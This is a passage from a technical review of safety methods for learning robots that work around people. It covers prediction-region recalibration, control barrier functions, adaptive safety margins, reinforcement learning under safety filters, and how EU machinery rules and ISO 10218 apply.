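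Two simulation studies show how large the effect can be. Both calibrate a prediction region, the area around a predicted path that should contain the other party's actual position with a chosen probability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction that the car's predictor ignores. The regions were meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs, but with a single calibration at the beginning, the share fell to nearly zero. The car's safety guarantee depended on the regions being right, although a pedestrian outside the region does not necessarily mean a collision.

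The shift can make a robot too cautious as well as too bold. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that plan around one another. With three vehicles, prediction regions calibrated only once missed the true position 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, the regions were so large that they missed only 0.3% of the time, against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Four rounds of recalibrating the regions and retraining the predictor brought the miss rates to 7.1% with three vehicles and 4.1% with two.

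Recalibration creates another feedback loop, because each new region changes how the car drives and so how others respond. As with DAgger, the loop settles if each response is weak enough. Binny and Dixit prove that it converges when the region's sensitivity to people's behaviour, multiplied by their behaviour's sensitivity to the region, is below 1. With three vehicles, the version that recalibrated without retraining seemed to have settled after four rounds, but its regions began to change again in later rounds.

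Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep the car safe during the rounds as well as at the end. After each round, they measure the radius q that would have contained the pedestrian. They then add an allowance for how far the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path. If the current radius r is larger than q, the next one is

r' = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how much the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 1.04 m. Going straight to 0.8 m would ignore the pedestrian's reaction to a car that now passes closer. In the simulation, this rule kept the regions at their target throughout, whereas recalibration without the allowance failed in the early rounds.

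The method needs an initial radius that the designer already knows is safe, a limit on how strongly people react, and fresh data for each round. The pedestrian simulation used 1,000 runs per round, which would be hard to collect on a real street. The method's convergence proof also requires κ to be below 1/3.

Hu names both methods as possible ways to extend the certificate. Both track changes in where people go, but a filter that relies on beliefs would also have to track changes in what the car infers about people, because their behavior may become harder or easier to interpret as they adapt to the car.

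## Safety limits that do not depend on the learner

Most failures of the belief-based filter in Hu's simulations followed a wrong inference about the person. A designer can avoid relying on such inferences by limiting the robot's motion regardless of what it infers. A robot with the wrong weights may then do its job badly but still stops in time.

### Stopping distance as a barrier

A robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be moving too fast to avoid it, as Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. A useful measure of safety is the distance that would remain if it braked as hard as it could:

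h = d − v²/(2a)

Here a is the robot's maximum deceleration. With a = 2 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 1 m, so h is 0.5 m when the wall is 1.5 m away. If h is negative, the robot will hit the wall whatever it does.

A *control barrier function* is a function like h that is negative everywhere in the failure set. In every state where it is zero or more, the robot must also have an action for which

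rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The value of h can fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near zero and not at all at zero, so it never becomes negative.

Let u be the robot's acceleration. The rate of change of h is then −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the wall is 5 m away. At 3 m it may keep its speed but not increase it. At 1.5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully.

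At each moment, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the planned one. Wang and colleagues contrast these gradual corrections with reachability filters that switch to a fallback action only at the edge of the safe set. Switching restricts the robot less in principle, but it can make the motion jerky if the planner keeps steering the robot back to the edge.

This calculation does not use the learned weights θ, so the robot still slows down and stops even if they reward driving into the wall. If the obstacle is a person instead of a wall, the filter needs a limit on how fast people move, but not a guess about their intentions. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m during the one second the robot takes to stop, so the robot must begin braking at least 2.6 m away.

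### A margin for unknown braking strength

Braking strength depends on the load and the floor, so the robot may have to estimate it. The stopping distance from speed v is pv², where the true value of p is 0.25 but the robot does not know this. The unknown parameter now describes the robot's own motion instead of a person's wishes.

Suppose the robot's estimate of p starts at 0.1 and its error halves with every update. The estimate converges, but the initial estimate gives a stopping distance of 0.4 m from 2 m/s, when the true distance is 1 m. If the robot starts braking 0.7 m from the wall, it crashes, and later updates cannot undo that. The filter therefore needs a bound on the current error, because convergence only guarantees that the error will eventually be small.

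An update to the estimate can also make the robot's current position unsafe by the robot's own calculation. At 2 m/s and 0.9 m from the wall, an estimate of 0.2 gives h = 0.1. If the estimate then rises to 0.25, h drops to −0.1 before the robot has moved. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez and Slotine (2022) acknowledge that a barrier chosen to match the current estimate may not keep a system safe. They restore the guarantee by adjusting how fast the estimate changes.

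Another solution is to base the margin on an error bound. If p is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the robot uses 0.5 and keeps 2 m away at 2 m/s. Suppose a braking test from that speed takes 1.06 m, with a measurement error of at most 0.1 m. This puts p between 0.24 and 0.29, and the required distance falls to 1.16 m. A second test that takes 0.92 m puts p between 0.205 and 0.255. Only values from 0.24 to 0.255 fit both tests, so 1.02 m is enough.

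Engineers call this *set-membership identification*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) combines it with adaptive estimation to supply bounds for barrier functions. The bound depends on the assumed measurement error. If a test reading could be 0.15 m too low, the robot might calculate that 0.95 m is enough and hit the wall. If p can change as the brakes wear, the range must also widen over time to keep the tracking error within the bound.

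Without any braking tests, the range never narrows, so the robot stays cautious but safe. Safety therefore doesn't require persistent excitation, although learning the true parameter does. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves this for a method that links the estimate's updates to the safety margin. According to the paper, handling parameter estimation and safety separately risks violations while the estimate is still settling.

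### Making the margin less cautious

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) proved safety for systems with unknown parameters, but its condition requires that h never decrease. In the wall example, the robot would have to brake fully however far it was from the wall.

*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) instead assumes a known limit on the parameter error and allows h to fall as far as a margin. For one parameter with a largest possible error E, the margin is

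E²/(2Γ)

where Γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the estimate changes. Halving E cuts the margin to a quarter, and doubling Γ halves it.

Some safety filters simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, and check that it would be safe. According to *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the exact condition depends on the true parameter error, which the robot doesn't know, so it has to use a bound on that error instead. The real motion may drift from the simulated one, and the safety margin can become very cautious if the simulation covers a long time or the parameter error could be large.

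In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) prove that a system can meet its safety and control goals with almost no excess caution and without excitation. They assume that the controller can measure the full state and that the unknown effects enter through the same channels as the control input. An unknown load on a motor can meet the second assumption, but a pedestrian's decision to step forward does not, because the motor cannot cancel it.

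### Reinforcement learning behind a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the performance a robot eventually reaches, even though it blocks exploration and overrides the learner's choices. Many engineers expect these interventions to make the robot learn worse.

They assume a *perfect* filter, which always keeps the robot in the largest safe set and replaces an action only if that action could take the robot out of it. The filter runs during both training and use, and the learner treats it as part of the environment.

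Under these conditions, the robot never fails during training, whatever the learner proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the resulting policy's reward is within ε of the best possible with the filter, it is also within ε of the best reward that any policy that never fails can earn.

For example, suppose a fast move near a wall would cause a crash, a medium one earns 5 points and a slow one earns 2. A safety filter replaces fast moves with slow ones. A learner that tries all three gets 2 points for choosing fast, 5 for medium and 2 for slow, so it settles on medium, the best safe choice. An overcautious filter that also replaced medium moves with slow ones would limit the learner to 2 points.

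The theorem requires the robot to start in the safe set, the reward to be bounded, and the reward, the laws of motion and the filter to stay the same over time. Learning from people can break these conditions. A person who adapts to the robot changes how the world responds, their corrections may change the reward, and a shrinking safety margin changes the filter. Safety here means a failure probability of exactly zero, so the filter must guard against every human action that is possible under the model, however unlikely. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes.

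Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Another filter used a learned value function and had some violations, but fewer than two standard learning methods without a filter. With either filter, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

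The stopping test works well here because the walls and pillars don't move. A car that has stopped in front of another vehicle may still be in danger.

### Keeping a camera-based policy where it works

A policy copied from demonstrations has usually been trained without a filter, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the policy acts on camera images, the designer may also lack a model of the scene. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) build a safe set for such policies from the demonstrations alone.

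The method generates new hand positions and angles around the demonstrated ones and scores each for how well the camera would see the goal object. It then uses a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene to produce the image the robot would see from each position and angle. The policy's image network turns this image into a list of numbers, and a second score measures how closely the list resembles those from the demonstrations. The product of the two scores is h. A recovery controller makes the smallest change to the policy's action that should keep the hand where the goal is visible and the view resembles the demonstrations.

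The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of two policies tested on a real arm that sorted sweets. Each entry in the first two rows comes from 50 runs. The last row combines unfamiliar starting positions, disturbances during the motion and new distracting objects.

| Condition | Diffusion Policy | With recovery | Crossway Diffusion | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sweet | 70 | 85 | 60 | 87 |
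| Three distracting sweets | 68 | 86 | 59 | 84 |
| Combined disturbances | 45 | 83 | 42 | 84 |

These are large gains without retraining. In simulation, recovery also raised Diffusion Policy's success at lifting a block from 68% to 99%.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the results. Ahmed and colleagues call it an "execution guarantee", meaning that the policy reaches its own highest success rate from inside the safe set. The real arm still failed about one time in seven. They also assume that a policy will succeed if it can see and recognise its goal, but acknowledge that this leaves out whether the robot can grasp the object.

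The printed formulas also need correcting. The controller's constraint is ∇h·u ≤ αh, which limits how fast h can rise. To keep the robot inside the set, the constraint must limit how fast h can fall, ∇h·u ≥ −αh. Neither score is ever negative, so their product cannot mark a position as unsafe unless the designer subtracts a cut-off from it.

### Wrong models, idle robots and wrong tasks

A filter's proof holds only if its model is right. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 2 m, but a filter that assumes 2 m/s² lets the robot get within 1 m of an obstacle at that speed. Derajić reduces one kind of error by training a neural network to predict only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle. The network can never add to that distance, so it cannot mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. It can still subtract too little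 for the robot's speed, and it offers no protection from an obstacle the sensors missed.

The failure set can also be incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues point out that spilling a liquid may be a serious danger in an older person's home but less so in a factory. A filter designed only to prevent collisions would allow the spill in both places.

Another objection is that strict limits can stop the robot from working, as they often did for the car that guarded against every hypothesis. The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't resolve this problem, because it compares the learner only with policies that never fail. If standing still is the only such policy, the robot will learn to stand still. Better estimates can reduce caution that comes from ignorance, as with the braking tests, but the robot must still allow for how far a person could walk.

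A filter also does not detect that the robot has learned the wrong task. A robot can bring a patient the wrong medicine without touching anything it should avoid. By preventing collisions, the filter may even hide a faulty learner, so it makes sense to record how often it intervenes. Barrier functions suit harms that a designer can describe as physical states, but for other harms the designer still needs evidence about what the robot has learned.

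### Freezing a model or updating it in use

If a designer freezes a model after testing, the robot uses the version that passed. The test results can still become outdated as people, objects or lighting change, and a frozen estimate of what a person wants does not update when they change their mind.

Updates can fix these problems, but each update may introduce new faults. Hu's certificate took about 56 hours of simulated driving. Even with many simulations in parallel, repeating such a test for every update would be difficult in a system that retrains continuously, such as AgiBot's SOP.

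A practical compromise is to update the task policy and freeze the filter. A barrier proof that covers every action the policy might propose remains valid after an update, but a failure rate measured with the old policy may not, because the new policy may visit states where the filter makes more mistakes. If the filter changes, the designer has to prove or test it again.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

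The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and most road vehicles, so it would not cover many of the systems in the studies above.

The strictest procedures apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and to such systems built into a machine. The manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised. This rule appears not to apply to a learned task policy behind a conventional filter, because the policy doesn't perform the safety function. A learned filter would probably need the outside assessment.

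The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets it to include trained models that no longer learn after deployment. This is not an official ruling, but it suggests that a frozen model may still need the outside assessment.

For learning machines more generally, the risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including during learning. The machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on safety-related decisions by its software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year.

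An adaptive margin that shrinks in use changes a safety setting, so the manufacturer would have to show that the change could not create a hazard. A proven error bound could help show this. Unplanned changes after sale can also count as a "substantial modification" if they increase the risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again.

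The technical file must include the results of design calculations and tests. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensors, it must also describe the data, development and validation, where appropriate. A reachability or barrier proof could count as a design calculation, although the Regulation neither requires one nor treats it as sufficient. The assessor would still need evidence that the model matches the machine and that the software implements the proven rule.

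The type of proof also matters. A reachability proof could show that an arm stays in its permitted space, but not that it performs the right task. A proof that an estimate stays bounded could support the rule against uncontrolled changes to parameters. A proof that the estimate eventually converges would add little to safety, since an accident could happen before then.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the deadline as August 2028 and objects that workers will lack AI-specific protection until then. The rules on self-evolving machines already provide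 some of this protection, but they don't replace the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data governance.

### The standard for industrial robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the industrial robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete robot applications and work cells. Part 1 excludes medical, consumer and public-facing service robots, so it does not cover a robot that carries cups at home or one that assists patients.

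Part 1 includes requirements for limiting stopping time and distance, restricting motion through software, and monitoring speed and separation from people. These functions resemble the barrier in the wall example. Machine learning does not appear in any of the standard's section headings.

As evidence, it requires verification and validation, which means checking that the design and safety measures meet the requirements and perform under specified conditions. A reachability proof could support the choice of a stopping distance, but a proof about ideal motion does not cover a broken sensor. The manufacturer would still have to show that the brakes stop the robot within that distance and that the safety function detects faults.
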